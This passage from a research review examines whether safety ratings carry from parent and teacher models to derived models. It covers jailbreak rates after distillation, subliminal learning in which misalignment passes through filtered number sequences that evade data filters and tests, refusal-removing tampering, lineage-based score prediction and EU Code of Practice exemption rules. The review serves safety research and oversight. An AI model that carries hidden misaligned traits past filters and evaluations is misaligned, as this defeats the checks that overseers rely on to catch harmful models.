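| None (the original student) | 79.75% | 65.77% | 81.96% |
| The student itself | 76.75% | 57.31% | 80.52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.25% | 9.62% | 84.38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.25% | 1.92% | 85.44% |

Knowing the student's weight parent would not help predict which of these results it would get. The teacher's own safety rating might not help either. All 1,000 attacks had succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test based on them would have given it the worst possible rating, yet it produced the safest student. When warned about an attack, it could explain the attack even though it had fallen for it without the warning. The student learned from these explanations, and a jailbreak test does not measure a model's ability to give them.

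Knowing which model was the teacher is not enough to predict how safe the student will be. When the student learned only DeepSeek-V3.2's final refusals, without the explanations, 80% of the HarmBench requests still succeeded. The teacher, the attacks and the number of examples were the same as in the run that reached 14.25%, and both students would have the same two arrows in a lineage graph.

This seems to conflict with the o1-mini experiment, in which simple refusals worked better than more elaborate responses, but the students were different. The o1-mini experiment used chat models that already refused most harmful requests, so training them on roughly 9,300 careful discussions of dangerous subjects could make them refuse less often. The R1 student initially refused little and writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may need examples of how to reason about an attack. DeepSeek-V3.2's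 explanations also always ended in a refusal, unlike the elaborate responses in the o1-mini experiment.

The comparison of teachers involved only one student, and the winning teacher may have had an advantage because the attacks were designed to beat it. That teacher and the student also come from the same developer and may share a style of reasoning. The researchers measured usefulness with questions on maths, science and general knowledge, which would not show whether the student had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

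### How a preference can pass through lists of numbers

In these experiments, anyone could read the training data and see what the teacher was trying to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that has no visible connection to them. They called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the basic experiment, which has four steps:

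1. Researchers take a language model and give it an instruction such as "You love cats." The model with this instruction is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any output that refers to the trait.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining examples. This copy is the student, and it never sees the instruction.
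4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student names the teacher's favourite animal much more often than the original model does. Control students, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, don't acquire the preference. The effect also occurs when the training data is computer code or written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way.

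In the basic experiment, the teacher and the student's weight parent have identical parameters, and the trait exists only in the teacher's instruction. A safety test of the parameters would find nothing wrong, and even a perfect lineage graph would show a well-rated model as both of the student's parents.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same parameters. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises their theorem: one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

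A simplified version shows why. Suppose both models start with parameters θ₀, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher a small distance d, to θ₀ + d. For a given prompt, let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

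d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. Changing the prompt changes J, but the conclusion still holds. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers therefore moves towards the parameters that made the teacher express a preference for owls or give harmful advice.

If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J, the result is no longer a square, and the guarantee no longer holds. But the argument doesn't show that transfer between unrelated models is impossible. It also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many steps and usually trains the student only on words sampled from the teacher.

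Blank and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly consistent direction, which they call a steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Cancelling it in a trained student removed more than half of the trait's effect. For some animals, the steering vector could not change the original model's stated preference, and the students didn't learn those preferences either.

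If this explanation is right, a trait should also seldom pass between different models, because each model represents "cat" by its own pattern of activity. The researchers tested whether a model's steering vector helped it predict trait-laden text from another model. The vector helped reliably only with text from the same model. This test is indirect, however, because the researchers measured prediction instead of training a student on the other model's output.

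### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained such students in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose initial weights, training text and text order they could vary separately. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

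| Teacher and student, trained on number sequences | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

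Transfer occurred in every condition far more often than chance would explain, so it does not require shared initial weights. They still make a large difference in Pythia, where the median gain without them was very small. This may be why earlier studies missed the transfer. But the largest gain between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order was 61 points, so the small median does not rule out serious individual cases.

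The experiment also shows how errors in ancestry records can mislead researchers. A published set of Pythia models was supposed to have different initial weights, but Tang and colleagues discovered that the models shared them. They had to train new models before they could run the test.

Shared weights mattered less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next word. With this richer signal, teachers and students built on the same model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, some of which combined models from different families.

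A test of a teacher model may not reveal how much of a trait it will pass on to its students. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a love of bears by training them on invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers with about the same score for this trait but greatly reduced how much of it their students acquired.

A data filter would not easily catch the trait either. The team counted how often a biased Pythia teacher used each number, then generated new sequences that matched only those frequencies, so no individual sequence contained a hidden message that a filter could have removed. Students trained on the new sequences still acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own sequences.

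These models are tiny by current standards, and nearly all the traits were favourite animals; the rest were favourite trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The results show that transfer can happen without shared weights, but they don't measure how often it happens in commercial distillation.

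### What the teacher and the data each contribute

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a more dangerous trait in larger models. They fine-tuned chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used them as teachers. Each student began as a copy of the original, well-behaved model and trained on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the responses to general prompts, the researchers removed any that looked misaligned.

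In the Llama family, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The table shows the students' rates after three kinds of training, each with general prompts or with maths problems.

| What the student learned from | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's text and its word probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
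| The teacher's probabilities for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The last row is the most troubling, because those students trained on no text written by the teacher. In a similar experiment, removing misaligned answers from the student's own text during training made no difference. In another run, the training text was correct solutions to maths problems, and the only input from the teacher was its probabilities. The student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

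The type of prompt strongly affected how much misalignment transferred. Maths problems transferred much less than general prompts, even though each pass over the data included more than six times as many maths problems. But the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared, so inspecting the training text would have been a poor way to predict it. The researchers compared a teacher with harmful habits in medical tutoring and another with harmful habits in summarising sports texts. Each teacher supervised students on its own responses and on the other teacher's. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring questions when trained on its own text and 62% when trained on the sports teacher's. For students of the sports teacher, the figures were 9% with its own text and 5% with the medical teacher's.

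Askin and colleagues also tested whether a well-behaved teacher could repair a misaligned student. All three kinds of training returned the students almost to the original model's level. The repair worked even when the training text was the harmful data that had caused the misalignment, because the teacher's probabilities outweighed it. Misaligned teachers, by contrast, passed on only part of their misalignment.

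The researchers suggest that repair is easier because the models had extensive safety training before anyone misaligned them. If so, the good teacher was helping the student recover behavior it had already learned, and a model like the R1 students may have less to recover. The teacher and student in these experiments also shared their starting weights, which is when transfer is most reliable. A safe teacher in a lineage record would therefore be weak evidence that a student with different starting weights had been repaired.

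### Where the studies disagree

The main dispute is whether subliminal learning can occur between unrelated models. Blank and colleagues explain why it should not, but Tang and colleagues observed it. Their results conflict less for number sequences, where transfer between different models was usually weak, than for on-policy distillation, where it was often as strong as within one model. Model size and chat training may also matter, since Blank and colleagues worked with chat models of four to eight billion parameters, while many of Tang and colleagues' experiments used a base model with 160 million.

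The two studies also disagree about which training methods pass on the trait. Blank and colleagues found that it passed only when they trained a small adapter with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the parameters with the simplest optimiser, after raising the step size considerably. Developers therefore can't rely on a different optimiser to avoid the problem.

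A third disagreement is about what carries the signal. Frequencies alone preserved much of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36% of it in OLMo, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of it. The signal may be in the frequencies for some models and in the order for others, so a filter designed for one model might fail on another.

### Searching for a trait that nobody has named

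Most proposed defences require developers to know which trait they are looking for. Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait by comparing several students. They use one teacher to produce training data for a variety of tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. The students should gain different skills, but a hidden trait should change all of them in much the same way.

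Suppose that three students move by 10, 4 and 4 units in a direction that represents a skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in a direction that represents the trait. The averages are 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so the skill would dominate a simple average. The method divides each average by the variance of the three movements, which is 8 for the skill and about 0.0067 for the trait. This gives the skill a score of 0.75 and the trait a score of 150. Researchers can then exaggerate the movement in the trait's direction and see how the model's behaviour changes.

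The method recovered hidden animal preferences in a Qwen model using seven new training tasks, without anyone specifying what to look for. Removing the direction it found suppressed the preference and had almost no effect on the tasks. However, the calculation always produces some direction, even when no trait exists, so people still have to interpret the result. The method also needs several students that share a teacher and a weight parent. R1's published students all started from different models, so the method could not compare them directly.

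### What a teacher edge should record

These experiments justify a separate kind of arrow for teachers in a lineage graph. Hugging Face has no label for distillation, and Cisco's definition of descent excludes training on synthetic data, so a record could omit the only route by which a student acquired a harmful trait. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, so even publishing all of it would reveal nothing about the teacher.

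A useful record would name the exact version of the teacher and any instructions it had. It would also state whether the student learned from text or probabilities, and what kind of prompts the developer used. In the example family, student S starts from B and imitates T. If T also descends from B, S and T share starting weights, and a hidden trait is more likely to pass from T to S. A hub could use the graph to flag such pairs automatically, but it shouldn't treat the absence of a common ancestor as proof of safety.

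As with fine-tuning, the evidence supports passing on warnings but not clearances. If testers find that a teacher model is misaligned, they have good reason to examine its student, even if the student trained only on filtered maths problems. A student still needs its own test even if its teacher refuses nearly every harmful request.

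## Prediction studies: how much a parent's score says about its child

Even an inexact inherited rating can be useful. If knowing a model's ancestors improves a forecast of its test results, a hub could use the family tree to decide which models to test first and how thoroughly.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined this for ability rather than safety. It used results for 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face project that ran the same tests on thousands of open models. The results covered about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks on knowledge, maths, reasoning and following instructions.

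### How lineage-regularised prediction works

The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell is marked right, wrong or unknown. Matrix factorisation, a method common in film recommendation, fills in the unknown cells by giving every model and every question a short list of numbers. To predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products.

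The study's version, lineage-regularised matrix factorisation, chooses the lists that minimise

E + λ₁(‖M‖² + ‖X‖²) + λ₂ Tr(MᵀLM) + λ₃ Tr(XᵀKX)

M holds the models' lists and X the questions' lists. E is the prediction error on the known cells. The second term discourages large numbers, which makes the method less likely to fit accidents in the data. The third term brings in ancestry. L is a table, called a graph Laplacian, that records which models are parent and child, and the term works out to

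Tr(MᵀLM) = Σ ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²

where the sum covers every parent-child link and mᵢ is the list for model i. The total therefore grows when a parent and child have different lists. The last term does the same for questions with similar wording, using a table K that links each question to the 20 most like it. The three λs set how much each term matters.

### Why the penalty acts like an average

A simpler version with one score per model shows what the ancestry term does. Let yᵢ be the measured score of a tested model and sᵢ the estimate for any model, and minimise

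Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

The first sum covers tested models and the second covers parent-child links. For an untested model, the best estimate is the plain average of its relatives' estimates. For a tested model with d direct relatives, it is

sᵢ = (yᵢ + λ Σ sⱼ) / (1 + λd)

which mixes the model's own result with its relatives' estimates. Unlike the averaging equation s = Ws, this has a useful solution, because the measured scores hold the estimates in place.

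A child's test result also changes its parent's estimate. Suppose a parent refuses 90% of harmful requests, its only tested child refuses 60%, and λ is 1. The estimates become 80% for the parent and 70% for the child. An untested second child gets 80%, but would have received 90% without the first child's test. Lowering the second child's estimate is sensible if the first child's result shows that models in this family lose refusals easily. But the parent's estimate also falls by ten points, so the method is as open to sabotage as upward blame, unless the system gives direct tests much more weight than family links.

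### How much ancestry improved the forecasts

The study compared its method with two others. One averaged the results of a model's relatives, which is close to an inherited rating. The other was a neural network that ignored parentage and used a model's size, its architecture and whether it was a fine-tune or a merge. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 1 is perfect.

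| Models in the test | Lineage-regularised method | Average of relatives | Network without parentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.460 |
| 200 models from many families | 0.579 | 0.523 | 0.256 |

The lineage-regularised method did best in both experiments. Within the Qwen family, however, averaging relatives did worse than ignoring parentage. These figures are rough because they come from only 18 test models (the 95% confidence interval for 0.719 runs from about 0.38 to 0.89). In the second experiment, which is more reliable, simply averaging relatives came close to the lineage-regularised method.

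Relatives' scores predicted some abilities better than others. In the Qwen family, the average of relatives' scores had a correlation of 0.612 with a model's own score on multi-step reasoning problems, but only 0.175 on following instructions. The study suggests that fine-tuning and merging change how a model follows instructions more than they change its specialised knowledge. Developers teach refusals in the same late stages of training as instruction-following, so refusals may be similarly hard to predict from a parent.

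The paper reports that the method's lead over the other two grew for models with no results of their own. The method also needed less data. In the Qwen family, it used results on 50 to 100 questions per model to match what the other methods achieved with 500 or more. Its forecasts of individual answers were still weak. In tuning runs, it gave a correct answer a higher chance of being right than an incorrect one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

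It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ancestry. None of the three methods was the same factorisation without the ancestry term, so the gain over the neural network may partly come from the question similarities or the different technique. Accuracy in the tuning runs barely changed as the weight on ancestry rose from one billionth to one thousandth. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that ancestry added little. The method treats every family link alike, regardless of how the child was modified. Correlation measures whether the forecasts put models in the right order, so a method that overrated every model by 20 points could still score 1.

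*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found a stronger effect with a simpler method. Only 300 of the about 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Predicting a model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest tested relatives, in any direction on the family tree, reduced the average error from 8.5 points to 3.1 and gave a correlation of 0.885. These relatives can include siblings, which may explain some of the method's success.

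### The closest evidence on safety

No published study appears to have repeated the lineage-regularised experiment with safety scores. A recent follow-up, *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), used family links to predict which new models people would like, rather than how safe they would be. The TruthfulQA result is not a substitute for a test with safety scores either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses (a correlation of 0.01).

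The closest study predicts a model's jailbreak rate from models that behave similarly instead of from its ancestors. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave 79 models 2,622 attack prompts. For each new model, they used its answers to a few prompts to find models that responded similarly, then predicted its jailbreak success rate from theirs. They combined this prediction with the new model's own results, using weights determined by the data. The model's own results received 17% of the weight with one prompt and 84% with 50. The similar models therefore counted for about as much as five to ten tests of the new model itself.

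With five prompts, the blend was more accurate than the average for other models from the same developer. That average only loosely reflects ancestry, since one developer's models may not descend from one another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals vary less within model families such as Llama and Qwen than between them, even across generations. But those families consist largely of developers' own releases, and the developers had reason to keep their safety training consistent. Helm and colleagues also tested one small Gemma model with 100 different sets of instructions, and its jailbreak success rate ranged from 22% to 80% with the parameters unchanged.

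Ancestry may predict which attacks work on a model better than it predicts how many work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, made from 25 collections of training text with three random seeds per collection. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 models. They then measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts succeeded against each model.

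| What two models shared | Correlation of success rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training text, different base models | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Siblings were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on its sibling 67% of the time, compared with 27% for a model trained separately on the same text. Testers who find an attack that works on one derivative therefore have good reason to try it on its siblings. However, the siblings in this experiment had received identical training data, unlike most siblings on Hugging Face.

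### Using the parent's rating as a starting estimate

A hub could also treat a parent's rating as a first guess and revise it as test results for the child arrive. Suppose the parent fails 5% of its safety tests and the child fails 15 out of 100. The child's measured rate of 15% has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/100), or about 0.036. The revised estimate is

(p₀/τ² + p₁/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Here p₀ is the parent's failure rate, p₁ is the child's measured rate, and σ is the standard error of p₁. τ is the usual size of the shift that this kind of modification causes, expressed as a standard deviation. The formula weights each rate by its precision, which is 1/τ² for the parent's rate and 1/σ² for the child's.

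| Usual shift (τ) | Weight on the child's own tests | Revised failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 41% | 9.1% | 4.6% to 13.6% |
| 0.12 | 92% | 14.2% | 7.5% to 20.9% |

These figures are illustrative, but the two shifts are close to the spreads that Taraghi and colleagues measured for two kinds of PEFT, about 3 and 11 points. The parent's score carries as much weight as 142 tests of the child in the first row and about nine in the second. Testing the parent more would not increase these numbers, because the formula already treats the parent's 5% as exact.

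If the parent's score is uncertain, it should count for less. The review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) describes the same principle, that the more two populations differ, the more heavily a study of one should discount data from the other. To account for the uncertainty in the parent's score, a hub would add its squared standard error to τ². If the parent's 5% came from only 100 tests, the first revised estimate would rise from 9.1% to 10.2%.

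### What the estimate needs

The method requires a measured τ for each kind of modification. Testers can't use the spread of the observed changes as τ, because some of that spread is test noise. If a parent and child both have a true failure rate of 5% and each takes 100 tests, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about three points. A hub that ignored this noise would set τ at about 0.03 for a modification that doesn't change the failure rate. If a modification usually raises the failure rate, the hub should also add the average increase to the starting estimate.

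We can estimate one such spread from Chang and colleagues' results. Repeating the same safety training with the examples in a different order shifted a model's overall jailbreak success rate by roughly two points. Full retraining would probably produce a spread of at least about that size, since these runs used the same data.

The tests must also be independent. If the 100 tests are 20 requests, each reworded five times, and the child always treats the five versions alike, the results provide only as much evidence as 20 tests. The standard error rises to about 0.08, and the revised estimate for the smaller shift is 6.2% instead of 9.1%. Counting the rewordings as separate tests would lead the hub to give the child's result too much weight. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows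 how to make cautious claims about programs that have passed every test when the tests may be related.

### Where the estimate fails

The formula breaks down when failures are rare. If the child passes all 100 tests, its standard error is zero, so the formula gives the parent's score no weight and estimates the failure rate at exactly 0%. A beta distribution, which suits pass-or-fail results, avoids this. With the same starting estimate of 5% and a spread of 0.03, it gives 1.7% after 100 passes. For the original example it gives 11.6%, which the simple formula approximates as 9.1%.

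Even the better calculation can't establish that a severe failure is very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 passes in a row. With fewer tests, a reassuring answer comes mostly from the assumption about the parent. To address this, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of possible starting assumptions and report the worst result. For a model that might help somebody build a weapon, the worst result is a more suitable basis for a decision than the most likely estimate.

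Deliberate removal of refusals causes a larger error. Suppose the record describes a derivative as an ordinary fine-tune with a usual shift of 0.03, but its maker has trained it to comply with every request and it fails 90 of 100 tests. The test result's standard error is also 0.03, so the formula weights the parent and the tests equally and estimates a failure rate of 47.5%. For laboratory studies that reuse old results, *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) recommends allowing from the start for the possibility that those results don't apply. If the hub assumed a 5% chance that the parent was irrelevant, and treated all failure rates as equally likely in that case, the same 90 failures would produce an estimate of about 89%.

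This remedy works only after somebody has tested the derivative. Before that, the parent's ordinary score may be a poor guide to what a determined person could turn the parent into. In jailbreak experiments on nine models, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that every safety-training method was vulnerable to tampering. It also found no clear correlation between a model's resistance to ordinary jailbreaks and its resistance to tampering, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

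Finally, a single estimate is not enough when tests disagree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), but tended to do worse on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that sound dangerous (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A hub would therefore need a separate starting estimate and a separate τ for each kind of behaviour.

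The same study also weakens the case for relying on ancestry at all. About ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, ranked models on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench almost as the full tests did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This reduced the testing needed by 97 to 99%, so a hub could run a short test on many derivatives that would otherwise have only a parent's score.

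## Rules that let one model's safety assessment cover another

European rules let a company skip some of the safety assessment for a new model when it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. This is probably the closest thing in law to an inherited safety rating.

The rules apply to very few models. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest safety duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries such risk. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI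 and xAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed at the time.

### Choosing a reference and comparing a model with it

The rule is in Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. A company first chooses a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. The company has put the model through the full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, has received the report. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication qualifies without this step.
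2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has the parameters and all the other information it would need to assess the model itself.
3. There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company can then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" if that model passes three tests:

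1. The company does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company can ignore negligible differences, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

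The company judges each risk separately. Every assessment has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A model can therefore qualify for one risk and fail for another, which avoids a single score that mixes different kinds of harm.

None of the conditions mentions ancestry, so the reference model could be the new model's parent, its sibling or another company's model. An earlier draft of the Code may have relied more on descent. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from the evaluation group METR that companies can adapt, has a section called "Similarly safe or safer models". METR updated the template after the final Code came out, and in an apparently older version the corresponding section is called "Safely derived models". The final rule fits the evidence better because it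 requires at least some testing of the new model.

The second test measures only ability, and the third covers refusals only if the company knows they have changed. A model can lose many of its refusals while its ability scores hardly change, as the medical model in *SafeTune* did. That model is far too small to fall under the Code, but a larger one with the same problem could pass the second test, and it would fail the third only if somebody had measured its refusals.

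The ability test is better evidence of safety when the company judged the reference model safe because it lacks the skill to help build a weapon. A less capable model probably lacks that skill too, whether or not it refuses harmful requests. But if the reference model has the skill and only its refusals or filters prevent misuse, a slightly less capable model may still be dangerous without the same safeguards.

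### Which duties the rule removes

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluation by outside experts | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required |
| New report every six months, for a company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Public summary of the safety report | Not required |
| The company's own risk assessment | Still required |
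| Safety report to the AI Office | Still required, with reasons for the choice of reference and the comparison |

Most of the dropped duties would have let outsiders check the company's work. The AI Office still receives the company's reasons and can question them, but independent evaluators and the public may have little chance to notice a mistake.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. If researchers discovered that the reference gives useful help with cyberattacks, for example, a model that the company cleared by comparison could stay on the market for those six months with no outside evaluation.

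Other parts of the chapter may force a faster response. A serious incident involving a "similar model" is a listed ground for updating a safety report, and the glossary defines similar models to include both reference models and the models compared with them. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the company must also add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Under the Code, warnings therefore carry over between models more readily than clearances, because an incident with one model can reopen the assessment of another, while a clearance requires a new comparison.

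### Why exemptions do not seem to chain

Suppose a company fully assesses model A, then releases model B without outside evaluation because B qualifies by comparison with A. The company might next want to use B as the reference for model C.

The text does not discuss chains directly, but it appears to rule this out for models released after the chapter's publication. A reference must have completed the full assessment. The passage about lost references describes the skipped steps as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which the company must then complete. On this reading, B has not completed the full assessment and cannot be a reference. A company could argue that B completed every step required of it because the rules allow the exemption, but this fits the passage less well.

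The restriction is a small burden on an honest company, because it can compare C directly with A. It also prevents small increases from adding up. If every comparison allowed a gain of one point on a benchmark, the tenth model in a chain could score ten points higher than A, the only model outsiders had tested. Comparing all ten directly with A would keep the limit at one point.

Older models are an exception. A model released before the chapter's publication can be a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, and even if it was derived from another model. This loophole should matter less over time, because new models that are more capable than those of mid-2025 will fail the ability test.

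### One large model and two smaller siblings

Campos illustrates the rule with a company that trains three models of different sizes at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The invented scores below show how the rule might apply to such a release. In this example, the company has given the small model extra training in programming.

| Quick benchmark (higher means more capable) | Large | Medium | Small |
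|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 55 | 44 | 30 |
| Working without supervision | 45 | 38 | 31 |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 41 | 56 |
| Manipulation | 62 | 58 | 47 |

The company starts with a full assessment of the large model, including outside evaluation, and sends the report to the AI Office. The large model cannot be a reference until the Office has its report. The chapter sometimes allows a company to send the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company could not use the large model as a reference in the meantime.

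The medium model passes the ability test for every risk. The company must still consider whether the model could cause harm in a new way and whether its safeguards are as good as the large model's. If the company made the medium model by distillation, it should measure refusals directly, because Gemma became easier to jailbreak than either its weight parent or its teacher after training on the teacher's careful answers.

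The small model qualifies for three risks but not for cyberattacks, where it scores six points above the reference. Outside experts therefore have to evaluate it only for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the company must publish a summary of the small model's report, because the exemption from publishing one does not specify whether a model has to qualify for every risk.

Campos calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and expects a company in this position to have very little to do specifically for the smaller models. The text requires somewhat more, since the company must still assess both models and report on them. But the clause is also broad because it sets no numerical limits for a "negligible" margin, a "minor" gain or a "material" increase in risk, and the company is the first to decide what these words mean.

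A good argument for some exemption of this kind is that outside evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on the most capable model than on three similar ones. The exemption is harder to defend when the models differ in which requests they refuse, a difference that a quick test of ability would not reveal.

### When somebody else modifies the model

Appendix 2 applies only to companies that already have duties under the Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person who modifies somebody else's model in principle takes on those duties when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

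If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the limit is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider only has to document the changes and the data used to make them. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the new provider has to assess and reduce the risks.

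Anything the original developer does to a model after the first large training run counts as work on the same model, even if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, notes that the final guidelines explicitly limit the one-third threshold to modifications made by others.

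The developer is still responsible for the model throughout its life and must keep its documentation up to date. If a deliberate change seriously undermines the earlier safety case, the Code requires a new full assessment before release. An outside modifier, by contrast, takes on the developer's duties only after a large change.

For modifications below the threshold, the law relies mostly on the original developer to anticipate risks. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code also requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A parent's assessment is therefore supposed to cover many of its future derivatives.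 That is a lot to expect for open models, given that *Model Tampering Attacks* found every safety-training method it tested vulnerable to tampering. If the parent is below the systemic-risk threshold, as most models on Hugging Face are, the Act does not require a systemic-risk assessment that its derivatives could inherit.

### How well compute measures a change in safety

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so someone who retrains all of a model's parameters would reach the threshold with about a third as much data as the original developer used.

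DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student shows how high this threshold is. Meta trained the student's weight parent, Llama 3.3, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the threshold would be about five trillion. Even if DeepSeek's 800,000 or so examples averaged a generous 10,000 tokens, three passes over them would total 24 billion tokens, about 1/200 of the threshold. Yet in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the student was much less safe than its weight parent when asked to run malicious code.

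Much smaller changes can also weaken safeguards, as the experiment with 100 Alpaca examples showed. Conversely, a company could use a third of the original compute to teach a model a new language, then restore its refusals, and it would become a provider even though the model was no less safe. The effect on safety depends heavily on what the training taught, which compute does not measure.

The rules for counting compute also treat a student's two parents differently. To estimate whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a company counts the compute used to train any parameters it started from or merged, but not the compute used to train a teacher. Merging two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the merged model would be presumed to have systemic risk without any further training. A student could stay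 below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it. The company does have to count the compute it used to generate the student's training data, unless that data is public.

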